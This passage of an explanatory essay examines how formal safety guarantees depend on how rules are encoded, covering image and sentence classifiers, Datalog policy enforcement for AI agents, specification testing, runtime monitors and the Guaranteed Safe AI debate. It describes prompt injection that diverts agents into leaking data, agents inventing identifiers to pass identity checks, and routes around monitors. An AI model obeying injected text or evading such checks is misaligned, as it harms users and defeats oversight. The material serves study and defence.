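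if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i, then f(x′) = f(x).

The condition suits linear arithmetic because each pixel needs only two inequalities. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), it can also be used where a full specification of correct behaviour is impractical.

The formula does not cover some harmless changes to an image. If a white digit on a black background moves one pixel to the side, some black pixels turn white, although a person sees the same digit. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, those pixels change by 1, so a certificate for ε = 0.4 does not cover the moved digit.

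Other changes are inside the set but alter what a person sees. With ε = 0.4, one can fade a white stroke to 60% brightness and draw a new stroke at 40%. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, used such changes against a digit classifier. There was a correct proof that, for 87% of the test images, no change within this limit could make the classifier give a wrong label, where "wrong" meant different from the original image's label.

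A program altered 100 digits within the limit, and one of the researchers altered another 50 by hand. Forty people then labelled samples of the altered digits. For 37 of the program's digits and 44 of the handmade ones, at least 70% of the people who saw the digit agreed on a new label. The classifier agreed with people on 63% of the program's digits and 12% of the handmade ones. It mostly kept its original labels, as the proof guaranteed, but those labels were now wrong.

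Training for robustness made this problem worse. When changes of at most 0.3 led people to label a digit differently, an ordinary network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, while a network trained to resist changes of that size never agreed with it.

A different ε does not solve the problem, because a harmful change can be the same size as a harmless one. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise of the same Euclidean size to the original. The noise is imperceptible, but any ε large enough to allow it also allows the change to a pineapple.

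A better measure of distance would help, but finding a perfect one is provably as hard as the classification task itself. A distance is *aligned* if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Given such a distance and one labelled example of each class, a program could classify any new image without error by giving it the label of the nearest example. Anyone who could write down an aligned distance for dogs would therefore already have the definition of a dog that verification was supposed to make unnecessary.

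The limit of 0.4 is unusually large, but much smaller limits have the same problem. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used CIFAR-10 photographs and a limit of 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. Their best network classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly under attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then examined the 2,629 attacked images that the network had misclassified, and judged that 727 no longer fitted their labels. About 280 of these clearly showed something else, and most of the people gave them the same "wrong" label as the network.

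If people labelled all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would be about 90%. The team's projections for ever larger networks and datasets also levelled off near 90%. Three colleagues are a small sample, and the attack was designed to fool a network, not them. Still, a classifier that satisfied the formula on every test image would have to give the old label to each of the 727, and that label would be wrong for the 280 or so that show something else.

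### Sentences as points

Text has no pixels to adjust, so verifiers of language classifiers work on *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model computes from sentences so that similar sentences get similar numbers. Each sentence becomes a point in a high-dimensional space, and "means the same" becomes "lies in this region". Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, study the mismatch between such regions and the meanings of sentences, which they call the *embedding gap*. One of their examples is a classifier that recognizes when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. Proposed laws would require an honest answer, but people can ask the question in endlessly many ways.

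Most points in a region do not correspond to any sentence, so a proof can cover infinitely many points without covering any sentence the researchers did not already have. Small regions are the easiest to verify and the most likely to contain no new sentences. After suitable training, one verifier succeeded on up to 98% of the small cubes around known questions about being human, but on at most 0.12% of cubes ten times as wide.

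Casadio and colleagues got better results by building regions from actual sentences. They took a question such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", produced variants with typing errors or changed words, and drew a box around the resulting points. A complete verifier proved that the classifier gives one answer throughout the box for up to 46% of these boxes, compared with 18% of cubes of similar volume. For questions that ask for medical advice, it proved this for up to 83% of the boxes. A new wording may still fall outside every box.

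A region can also contain a sentence that does not belong there. The researchers asked a language model to rephrase a message in which the writer says they like chatting to a human and asks "are you one?". The model produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the recipient is human. If that sentence falls inside a verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will mistake it for a question about being human.

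Other encodings of "same meaning" rely on the embedding in different ways. *S-GBT* (2026) treats each word's nearest neighbours in the embedding space as synonyms and lets an attacker replace the word with any one of them. Words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts, so "increase" and "decrease" can be neighbours. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) represents a kind of change by directions in the space and assumes that similarity to a word's embedding measures how strongly the word's meaning is present.

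*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) is more explicit about who decides what a sentence means. Its users list some edits that keep the meaning, such as replacing a word with a synonym, and some that change it, such as adding "not". The program checks whether every edit on the first list moves the embedding less than every edit on the second. The check uses exact arithmetic, but it covers only the listed edits, and the users decide which list each edit belongs on.

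### One rule, two encodings

Rules for AI agents have the same difficulty. An *agent* here is a language model that can use tools, for instance to read files and send email. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a program that checks each proposed action against a set of rules before the action takes effect. The rules are written in *Datalog*, a decidable logic of facts and if-then rules in which every query on a finite set of facts gets a definite answer.

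Take the rule "do not send customer data outside the company". In Datalog it might be

Deny(a) ← Outside(a), CustomerData(a).

This blocks an action a if its recipient is outside the company and the action contains customer data. Somebody still has to define the two predicates on the right, and that involves most of the decisions, even though the line already looks like a faithful translation.

One option is *matching*. A message contains customer data if its text includes a name, address or account number from the customer table. Another is *tracing*, which follows where information came from:

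CustomerData(e) ← FromCustomerTable(e)

CustomerData(e) ← DependsOn(e, e′), CustomerData(e′).

The first line labels anything the agent reads from the table. The second passes the label on to anything that depends on labeled data, through any number of steps. Suppose that under both options "outside" means the recipient's email address does not belong to the company. The two encodings then disagree about ordinary messages.

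| Email | Matching | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| "Complaints rose 12% in March", to the company's outside accountant, after the agent read the table | Allowed | Blocked |
| "Our biggest client in Leeds is close to bankruptcy", to a journalist, after the agent read the table | Allowed | Blocked |
| A restaurant booking for a guest named by the user, who happens to be a customer; the agent has not read the table | Blocked | Allowed |
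| An order confirmation to the customer who placed the order, with her name and address from the table | Blocked | Blocked |
| The full customer list, to a contractor with a company email address | Allowed | Allowed |

Most managers would probably want to allow the first email and block the second. Neither encoding can distinguish them, because both are summaries without any matching text. Most would also allow the order confirmation, although the customer is outside the company and the message contains customer data. The original sentence is too strict here, and people would normally read an exception into it. Whether the contractor counts as an outsider may depend on a contract that neither encoding represents.

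Tracing can also block harmless emails. FORGE records each message from a language model as depending on everything in its conversation history. This over-approximation does not miss any dependency within that history. But once the agent has read the customer table, tracing would block every later email to an outsider in the same conversation, even one that contains no customer data.

Suppose a spreadsheet has no label, and nobody has recorded whether it came from the customer table. Datalog treats every fact it cannot derive as false, so the spreadsheet does not count as customer data and the agent may send it. Another reasonable way to write the same English rule would block every outside email that depends on a file without a "public" label, so the agent could not send the spreadsheet.

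An SMT encoding can give a third result, in which the solver can prove neither that the email is permitted nor that it is forbidden. This may happen if the formulas don't specify where the spreadsheet came from, because the solver can then find one case in which the email breaks the rule and another in which it doesn't. Someone still has to decide what the agent does in that case. FORGE has a similar setting for actions that no rule allows or denies.

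Palumbo and colleagues tested two kinds of policy against an attack in which a document contains instructions for the agent to email secret merger plans to an outsider. The first lets the agent email only people whose security clearance is at least as high as its own. The second blocks an email to an outsider if the email depends on both sensitive data and an untrusted source. Each policy stopped the attack in all five trials and still let the agent complete a harmless task. An agent that was only instructed not to leak secrets sent the plans every time.

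The two policies still give different results for actions outside this test. If an employee asks the agent to email the merger plans to an outsider, and the agent has read nothing untrusted, the clearance policy blocks the email and the other policy allows it. The same happens when an agent with top-secret clearance tries to send an outsider a greeting. The trials could not reveal these differences, because the malicious instructions always came from an untrusted document and the harmless email always went to an insider.

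A larger comparison did show a difference. It used AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary office, banking and travel tasks, and 949 cases in which a tool returns text meant to divert the agent. In the results below, every agent saw the user's request again after each batch of tool results.

| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| No consequential action after the agent has seen untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% |
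| Each action and its details must fit the user's request | 0.9% | 62.5% |

Both policies encode roughly the same aim, that strangers should not control the agent. They are almost equally secure in this test, but the agent completes nearly twice as many tasks under the second encoding.

### What FORGE does not guarantee

FORGE guarantees that an action never takes effect if the rules deny it. Palumbo and colleagues state that this requires FORGE to intercept every relevant action and to receive facts that correctly describe what happened. An agent that opens a raw network connection can bypass the interception. In the AgentDojo tests, FORGE did not check the agent's final answer to the user, and the attacks that still succeeded worked through that answer.

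The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the rules are right. If the policy permits an unsafe action, FORGE permits it too. The researchers treat the policy's correctness as a separate responsibility of whoever writes it. A language model can draft the rules from ordinary English, but the researchers say this translation has no formal guarantee and needs checking before use. They check that each English requirement has at least one rule and that each rule has a basis in the English text.

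Careful translation can still be worthwhile. One study translated long English policies for airline and retail customer service into Datalog and tested three language models as agents. With the rules enforced, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. However, one of the three models did slightly worse on the airline tasks with enforcement.

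### How often does machine translation get a rule right?

A translation is *syntactically* wrong if it is not a proper formula, which a computer can detect immediately, and *semantically* wrong if it is a proper formula with the wrong meaning. For example, the rule "send the file only if the manager has approved" should be translated as "send → approved". The formula "approved → send" is also well formed, but it forbids keeping an approved file back and permits sending one without approval. A verifier can still prove that an agent obeys this incorrect formula.

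*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that translation is the main bottleneck in verifying agents' plans. Leading models produced well-formed temporal-logic formulas more than 90% of the time, but these formulas often failed to capture the intended property. On a benchmark for PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, GPT-4o wrote well-formed descriptions 96.1% of the time but correct ones only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model wrote correct descriptions 34.2% of the time.

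These figures are weak evidence about safety rules today. A planning problem describes a starting situation and a goal, whereas a safety rule restricts actions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably do better. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty, because each rests on only one or two studies in narrow fields. But the gap between the two kinds of error seems likely to last, because software can automatically reject a malformed formula but not one that means the wrong thing.

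In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models translate English into the input language of SMT solvers. They used a solver to check whether each translation was equivalent to a reference formula. On short reasoning problems, five small models without special training matched the reference on 4% to 43% of first attempts. A small model trained with the paper's method matched it on 44% of first attempts, and at least once in ten attempts on 55% of problems.

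The second figure is of limited use in practice because someone with a new rule has no reference formula, so they cannot tell which of the ten attempts is right. The test was also easier than writing a rule from scratch, since the models were given the predicates in advance. A solver can check whether a translation combines Outside and CustomerData in the same way as the reference, but not whether either predicate fits the English word it stands for.

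Disagreement between translation attempts is a useful warning sign. Hou and colleagues have a large model translate each sentence ten times and use a solver to group equivalent translations. The largest group is likely to be correct if it contains nearly all the translations, but it is much less reliable if they spread over many groups. In training, the method drops such scattered cases or combines the two leading candidates. But all ten attempts can share a misreading. If they all take "outside the company" to mean a foreign email address, the contractor still gets the customer list.

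### When a classifier decides

For some predicates, nobody can write a workable definition. In one of FORGE's case studies, a personal assistant knows about a person's private life and also answers questions from that person's manager. The assistant is allowed to tell the manager when the person is busy, but not why. No list of forbidden words could cover every reason, so the rule uses a predicate that is evaluated by a language model, which judges whether the answer gives reasons.

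When the manager asked whether Alex was free that week, the assistant's first draft mentioned doctor's appointments, a family dinner and stress over a failed client pitch. The language model classified the draft as giving reasons, and FORGE blocked it. The second draft gave only times, so FORGE delivered it.

The logic in such a rule is still exact, so FORGE certainly blocks the message if the predicate is true. But the rule now guarantees that nobody receives a message in which the *classifier* found a reason. Concluding that nobody receives a message that *contains* a reason requires the further premise that the classifier never misses one. Palumbo and colleagues call this kind of check "inherently probabilistic" and point out that a single miss is a breach of privacy. They leave the check's error rate under attack as an open problem.

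Repeated attempts add to the risk. If each new wording had an independent 2% chance of getting past the classifier, an agent with 50 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. FORGE limits this risk by showing the assistant only its rejected draft and the reason for the rejection, so the assistant can remove private details from the new draft but has no source from which to add more.

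Errors also combine when a rule uses several learned predicates. If one classifier recognizes 95% of outside recipients and another recognizes 95% of customer data, a rule that needs both catches only about 90% of violations, assuming the errors are independent. With tracing, a single error can do more damage, because if a classifier fails to label one file as customer data, every later email that depends only on that file looks harmless.

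Most classifiers produce a score, but a Datalog fact must be either true or false, so someone has to choose a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a message that scores 0.49 counts as harmless and one that scores 0.51 counts as harmful, and the rules that follow treat both answers as certain. Palumbo and colleagues suggest a probabilistic version of the language that would carry the uncertainty through to the decision, but someone would still have to choose how much risk justifies blocking an action.

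Measuring the error rate on past messages gives a statistical guarantee like the one for perception errors. Both guarantees require new inputs to resemble the old ones, but an attacker has a strong incentive to write messages that don't.

Fixed tests avoid this randomness, but they can also fail to match the word they stand for. Another of FORGE's policies lets a coding agent publish its work only after a security scan has passed. The rule as printed checks for the letters PASS in the scanner's report. The report of a failed scan would also satisfy the rule if it quoted code containing PASSWORD, unless the report's format prevents this. Agents may also find such gaps. In one study that Dantas and colleagues describe, agents invented user identifiers to get past customer identity checks.

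"Harm" is harder to encode than any of these words. A list of harmful actions will be incomplete, and the same action can be harmful in one situation and helpful in another, so a rule against harm usually ends up relying on a classifier. Exact rules can still limit the damage from the classifier's mistakes. In the case study with the manager, Palumbo and colleagues divided the assistant into four agents with separate memories. Fixed rules, without a classifier, decide which agents can question which others, and they allow only 4 of the 12 possible directions. If the language model misses a private detail, the detail can pass between agents only in those four directions.

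## How can one test whether an encoding leaves something out?

Under both encodings of the rule about customer data, the contractor could receive the full customer list. A solver cannot detect such a gap, because the formula permits the email. People can find gaps by reading the formula carefully or by testing the encoding much as they would test a program. No test can show that an encoding is complete, but each check below finds certain kinds of mistake.

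### Can anything satisfy the assumptions?

Suppose the corridor robot has one-second cycles, so that its rule includes v ≤ p. An engineer adds that the motor cannot run slower than 1 metre per second, and that the proof only needs to cover the last metre before the obstacle:

v ≥ 1

v ≤ p

p < 1

No numbers satisfy all three of these lines, so a solver can prove from them that the robot never hits the obstacle and also that it always does. One can detect such a vacuous proof by running the solver on the assumptions alone, without the requirement, to check whether any values satisfy them. Here the solver returns "unsat", meaning that none do.

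This check misses some empty proofs. The formula "always (alarm → eventually stopped)" is true of any model in which the alarm never sounds, even one with many runs. A tool can detect this by replacing "eventually stopped" with "false" and checking again. If the formula still passes, the original result did not depend on whether the system stops.

In the 1990s, IBM's Haifa laboratory found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues are more cautious in *Vacuity in practice*, noting that users do not regard every vacuity as a problem and that some versions of the vacuity check are slow.

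The basic check tests only whether the assumptions are satisfiable, so one possible case is enough to pass it. Assumptions that hold only while the robot is standing still would pass, but the proof would be useless. Vacuity checks also cannot find a requirement that nobody wrote down.

### Breaking the system on purpose

*Mutation* means making a small, usually harmful change to a system and running the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification does not forbid the change.

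The corridor rule has two conditions, v ≥ 0 and p − Tv ≥ 0. The proof fails if p − Tv ≥ 0 is dropped, as it should, but it still succeeds if v ≥ 0 is dropped, even though the robot may then reverse at any speed. This is because the encoding contains nothing behind the robot that it could hit, and somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable. Dropping p − Tv ≥ 0 would also have exposed the wrong sign in the printed law of motion.

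Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues tried this in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They used IronFleet, a verified program that runs one service on several computers so that the service survives if one crashes. A client that gets no reply sends its request again, and the server has to recognize the duplicate, or it might add 1 to a counter twice. IronFleet handled duplicates correctly, but when the researchers disabled this feature by changing seven lines, the proof still passed because the specification did not require it.

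They also wrote a tool that makes such changes at random. It needed an average of 18 attempts to find an equivalent change in one function and 8,015 in another. In *Towards Strengthening Formal Specifications with Mutation Model Checking*, Cordy, Lazreg and colleagues report two case studies in which the specifications detected only 40% and 60% of random changes.

Another test is to make the specification stricter without changing the program. If the proof still passes, the program does something useful that the original specification did not require. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues) combines this test with an automatic search for outputs that the specification leaves unconstrained, and with small proofs about single cases. For example, a sorting specification should reject [42, 500] as the sorted form of [42, 1, 500]. A specification that requires only ascending order accepts it,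 and also accepts a program that always returns an empty list.

Researchers found ten errors in the specifications of six real verified systems. The specification of an Amazon encryption library would have accepted a program that "encrypts" every message as a single zero byte. Mutation, which makes small changes to a specification, led the researchers to two of the ten errors. Across all their experiments, 61 stricter mutated specifications survived, and 13 of those were false alarms.

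Three of the errors were in QBFT, a protocol that lets computers agree on the next block of a blockchain even if some of them are malicious. The specification made malicious computers too weak by not letting them forward certain signatures they had received, and too strong by letting them use signatures they had never received. These errors cancelled out, and the safety proof passed. When Goldweber and colleagues corrected only the first error, the proof failed.

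Mutation can change only what is already in the program or the encoding. The corridor model has no variable for a child, so mutating it cannot produce a case in which a child is in the corridor.

### One formula too strict, one too weak

In the aircraft example, the larger octagon contains the 500-foot circle and the smaller one fits inside it, so the two *bracket* the circle. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) similarly look for two formulas that bracket a rule written in English. A *sufficient* formula implies the rule and is therefore safe to enforce, while a *necessary* formula follows from the rule, so others can rely on it.

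One of their cases is an Amazon rule that all methods of a web service must have logging enabled, where a method is an operation that other programs can call. A language model translated the rule ten times, and a solver sorted the results into four groups of equivalent formulas. The two largest were:

- There is at least one method, and every method has logging (three translations).
- If there are any methods, every one of them has logging (four translations).

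The formulas give different results only for a service with no methods, which satisfies the second formula vacuously. A majority vote would choose that formula, but Amazon treats a service with no logging as a violation.

Acar and Goldweber's program starts from the strictest formula. Before it moves to a weaker one, the solver computes exactly which extra cases the weaker one would allow, and a language model classifies whether the rule allows them too. Here the extra cases are services with no methods. The model classifies them as not allowed, so the program keeps the strict formula as the sufficient one. A search in the other direction starts from the weakest formula and checks whether the rule guarantees what a stricter one adds. The rule does not require any method to exist, so this search stops at the second formula. The two results still differ on whether a service with no methods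 complies, and a person has to decide that.

A wrong "yes" from the language model can let a violation through, while a wrong "no" only makes the sufficient formula stricter than necessary. Acar and Goldweber proved in Lean that the method is safe if the model never gives a wrong "yes".

The test used 64 Amazon rules. All the translations were equivalent for 44 of them. The table shows the other 20, with an expert's formula as the reference.

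| How the formula was chosen | Matches the expert | Stricter than necessary | Too weak | None chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracketing | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest group | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Language model picks the most consistent translation | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Language model judges each formula as a whole | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The last row uses the same language model as the first, so the improvement comes from asking about small differences between formulas.

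On a larger set of 152 statements, Acar and Goldweber confirmed three selections that were too weak because of a wrong "yes". In ten more cases, none of the translations was strict enough. The program should then report that it found nothing, but the current version starts from the strictest translations without checking them. The researchers found these ten cases by hand and count them as abstentions. If the ten count as errors instead, at least 13 of the 152 selections (about 9%) were too weak. The true number may be higher, because the researchers examined only cases that a language model had flagged.

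Bracketing also cannot find a mistake that all the translations share. The same model wrote and judged the translations, which makes a shared misreading more likely. Acar and Goldweber write that "no proof can show that a formula captures an English sentence."

### Trying it on the real system

Acar and Goldweber set up compliant and non-compliant services on Amazon's cloud to establish what the 64 rules really allow. Engineers can check a world model similarly by *replaying* a verifier's counterexample, which means putting the real system in the same situation and comparing what happens with the counterexample.

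If the real system fails in the same way as the model, the fault is real, as with the aircraft networks that still led to collisions without rounding. If it does not fail, the over-approximation may have added a run that cannot happen. Engineers should also look for real behaviour that the model rules out, even if it is harmless. For example, if a robot ends up 3.9 metres from the obstacle and the model allows only 4, the premise that the model covers all real behaviour is false.

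A successful proof leaves no counterexample to replay, but engineers can test the system at the edge of what the proof permits. Suppose the real corridor robot brakes at 5 metres per second squared. In each test it starts 10 metres from the obstacle, drives for one cycle of one second and then brakes. At 3 metres per second, it stops with 6.1 metres to spare. At 10 metres per second, the most the rule permits, it crashes, which exposes the assumption that the robot can stop instantly. (The obstacle should be made of foam.)

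Replay is still testing, so it covers only situations that somebody thought of and could set up.

### Checking the model during operation

A *runtime monitor* is a program that checks a condition while the system operates. Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex automatically derives this condition from the model in the safety proof. Prebet and colleagues use a simple car to explain the method, which works the same way for the corridor robot.

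Let v⁺ be the speed after the controller has acted. In the model, the controller picks any speed w and may continue only if w obeys the rule. The model therefore permits the new speed if

there is a w with w ≥ 0, p − Tw ≥ 0 and v⁺ = w.

Since w has to equal v⁺, one can eliminate it, which leaves

v⁺ ≥ 0 and p − Tv⁺ ≥ 0.

The full condition also requires the controller to leave p unchanged and reset its clock. ModelPlex performs these steps with the proof rules of differential dynamic logic, so the safety proof covers any action that passes the check.

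Suppose the robot is 6 metres from the obstacle, T is one second and the controller proposes 7 metres per second. Then p − Tv⁺ is −1, so the monitor replaces the command with a fallback such as v = 0. The operator learns that the controller broke the rule, but the theorem still applies because the robot carries out a permitted action.

A monitor can also compare the robot's motion with the model. If the robot approaches an obstacle at 2 metres per second, the distance between them should fall from 6 metres to 4 in one second. If the sensor then reports 3.5, the model no longer describes what is happening, and the theorem does not apply. The operator cannot tell from this reading whether the wheels slipped, the sensor failed or the obstacle moved.

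The monitor may detect the difference too late. Suppose the robot drives at 6 metres per second from 6 metres away, as the rule permits, but the obstacle is a person walking towards it at 1 metre per second. They collide after 0.86 seconds, before the monitor detects the difference at the end of the one-second cycle. More frequent checks would help only if the robot still had room to brake. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 3.6 metres and 1.2 seconds to stop, and the person walks another 1.2 metres in that time, so the robot has to start braking within the first 0.17 seconds to stop before they meet.

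A monitor restores safety only if there is also a proof that the fallback works from every state in which the alarm can first sound. For some assumptions no such proof is possible. For example, weak brakes may go unnoticed until the car has to brake hard, which is too late. A monitor also depends on its sensors. If the distance is 6 metres but the sensor reports 8, the monitor approves a speed of 7 metres per second, which is unsafe at the true distance.

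### Where faults remain after a proof

Fonseca and colleagues also looked for faults in IronFleet and two other verified systems, Verdi and Chapar. They spent more than eight months searching specifically for errors in the protocols, the verified rules by which the computers coordinate. They found 16 bugs, none in the protocols.

| Part of the system | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 | |
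| Code and libraries that connect the protocol to the network and the disk | 11 | A server erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk. |
| Specifications | 2 | A check for a missing photo looked at the accompanying post instead, so it could never fail. |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool overlooked that the prover had crashed and reported success. |

IronFleet's package contained a prover with the wrong libraries, so the prover crashed every time. Combined with the build tool's error, this could make any program pass, even one that asserted "false".

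The 11 bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions. One read from the network can return only part of a message, but Verdi's developers assumed it would return the whole message, and the server crashed when it didn't. Another server ran out of a kind of memory that the proof did not cover.

The proofs did work for the parts they covered. In four widely used unverified systems, users and developers reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems are much larger and have more features.

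Their results suggest testing the interfaces first. The faulty parts typically had only a few hundred lines of code. The researchers built a toolkit that duplicates messages, interrupts disk operations and checks whether the verifier rejects incorrect programs. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

This was a small study of three research prototypes, but a case from 2026 fits the pattern. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a test that fed unusual inputs to a version of zlib verified in Lean. According to the results quoted by jmason.ie (2026), 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the application's own code, and the two bugs found were both outside what the proofs cover. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run.

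A verifier's core can also contain bugs, although Fonseca and colleagues found none there. In July 2026 somebody published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. According to Openwall (2026), both Lean's kernel and an independent checker accepted it, and three days later a programmer traced it to a bug in the kernel. A second checker is therefore useful, but it can also accept a false proof.

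### Writing a guarantee that others can check

Nobody can check the statement "the robot is provably safe". A useful guarantee names the exact version of the controller, gives the formula and its units, and explains the formula in plain words, including that p ≥ 0 lets the corridor robot touch the obstacle at full speed. The guarantee should then list each assumption with a way to check it and a response if it fails. With T = 0.1 seconds, the list might begin like this:

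| Assumption | How to check it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| No cycle lasts longer than 0.1 seconds. | A separate timer | The timer stops the motors. |
| The obstacle stands still. | Compare successive distances | Stop the robot. The guarantee no longer applies. |
| The sensor reports the true distance. | Measure by hand before each shift | Take the robot out of service. |
| The robot stops instantly. | Brake from the highest permitted speed | Repeat the proof with a braking distance. |

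The last assumption is false for every real robot, and readers can notice this much more easily in a list than in an equation of motion. The guarantee can also include one realistic situation that satisfies all the assumptions, to show that the proof is not vacuous. It can also list a few changes to the controller that make the proof fail. If the requirement began as an English rule, readers also need to know whether the formula is meant to be stricter or weaker than the rule.

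For an AI agent, the list has to cover the monitor itself. Palumbo and colleagues say FORGE's guarantee does not cover any policy that allows actions that could compromise the monitor, such as changing the policy. An operator can check for this before deployment by looking at which files and processes the agent is allowed to modify.

Even a short note can help other programmers see what a specification leaves out. IronFleet's developers did not consider the missing requirement about duplicate requests a bug, because they understood the specification differently. In response, they added a comment to the source code explaining that the specification does not cover duplicates.

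## Can proofs relative to a model carry the safety of advanced AI?

The corridor robot's guarantee fits in a short table because the robot can only drive forward or stop. An AI system that writes software and designs molecules can affect the world in far more ways, and a proof that it is safe needs true assumptions about all the ways that matter. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can write those assumptions down.

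Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, think proofs relative to a model can be made good enough to be useful. They propose to combine a powerful AI with a world model that describes how its outputs affect the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that has to approve each output before it takes effect. The world model should include all future effects that bear on the specification and, "if feasible", over-approximate them conservatively. That condition weakens the coverage premise, because where over-approximation isn't feasible, the AI may do something harmful that the model leaves out.

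A system can be called "guaranteed" safe and still carry some risk. The verifier may prove that a violation is impossible in the model, or that its probability stays below some limit. In the weakest version, the verifier only estimates that probability, and the estimate improves with more computation.

The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Each distribution covers events with known odds, such as a motor failure. The model returns a set because the odds of other events, such as which way a pedestrian will walk, are unknown, and the guarantee has to hold for every distribution in the set. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour as having unknown odds because a model that predicted it accurately would itself be a general AI.

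The model itself may be wrong, and they give a simple formula for how much this weakens the guarantee. If the chance of a model error is at most ε per step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a robot that takes ten steps a second, an ε of one in a million guarantees only a 42% chance of staying safe for a day. Raising that to 99% requires an ε of about one in 86 million.

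No verifier can supply ε, because ε describes how the model relates to the world. ε also has to hold for the particular AI under test. An AI that searches for high-scoring plans may seek out the rare situations where the model is wrong, since a plan that exploits an error can score better than any plan that would work in reality.

### Making the model finite

Physical world models contain continuous quantities, and Dalrymple agrees with critics that coarse-graining these into finitely many states is a crucial part of verification. He expects AI to learn most of the coarse models. Bounds proved on the finite model can still be sound for the continuous one, for instance if the finite model stores a range of probabilities for each transition between states.

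Suppose a delivery drone flies beside an airfield that it must not enter. Each second, a gust blows it over the boundary with a probability between 0.1% and 0.3%, depending on its position within its cell. For a ten-second flight, the verifier uses 0.3% for every second and bounds the total risk at 2.96%. If the permitted risk is 2%, the drone cannot fly, although the true risk may be as low as 1%.

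Dalrymple considers this kind of failure acceptable, because an AI without a good enough bound is never released from containment. This is right for failures caused by imprecision. But if the continuous model underestimates the gusts, the same calculation can lead to the approval of a drone that should have been grounded.

Dalrymple thinks the hard part is creating a framework for building large world models out of smaller ones. Modelling the drone alone takes probabilities for the wind, differential equations for the battery, discrete events for the radio link and sets of possible behaviours for pedestrians. A proof about the whole has to combine these and show that each part meets the assumptions about it that the other parts depend on.

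Learning the models from data does not remove the problem. A learned wind model could be right on 99.9% of days and still be wrong in every storm. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety. Errors can enter through observations, memory or the predictions themselves, and they can persist when the model learns from its own results.

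### Dickson's objections

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* as one of the two most substantive critiques. Dickson points out that engineers used a formal tool to check the landing software for the Mars rover Perseverance, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. An analysis he cites attributes about 20% of the risk of a failed Mars mission to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk. Dickson argues that models of physical systems give estimates, which engineers don't call guarantees.

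The most serious AI risks also involve human bodies and minds, which are much harder to model than a spacecraft. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. We also lack the data to start such a simulation of a person. Researchers at Google needed 1.4 petabytes to map a millionth of a human brain, and at that rate a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

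Martinez Suñe replies that Guaranteed Safe AI does not require a 0% failure rate, because the specification can set a permitted probability of harm. Dickson had partly anticipated this reply, arguing that an estimate that a machine will make a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time is much less interesting than a guarantee that it never will.

Another reply is that engineering already works this way. Engineers take the strength of a gear or a bearing from physics and experiments, then calculate whether the whole machine will hold. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence that models make things safer, but weaker evidence for guarantees, because people learned the 0.4% figure by observing how many bridges collapsed.

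Unlike a bridge, software can also face an opponent. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain memory cells repeatedly until bits flip in neighbouring cells. A correct proof about the software can fail to rule this out because its model of memory leaves out electrical interference. Ordinary use rarely triggers the fault, but an attacker can trigger it on purpose, and so might a capable AI.

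Dalrymple and colleagues give two more answers to the general complaint that the world is too complex. First, they argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right. Second, they argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a dangerous AI needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the verifier might approve.

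### A DNA screen and a drone

The strength of Dickson's objections depends on the claim being proved. A DNA synthesizer makes DNA to order, and a screen is supposed to stop it from making anything dangerous. In one passage, Dalrymple and colleagues want synthesizers that provably cannot make "certain pathogens". In another, they want an AI to verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit.

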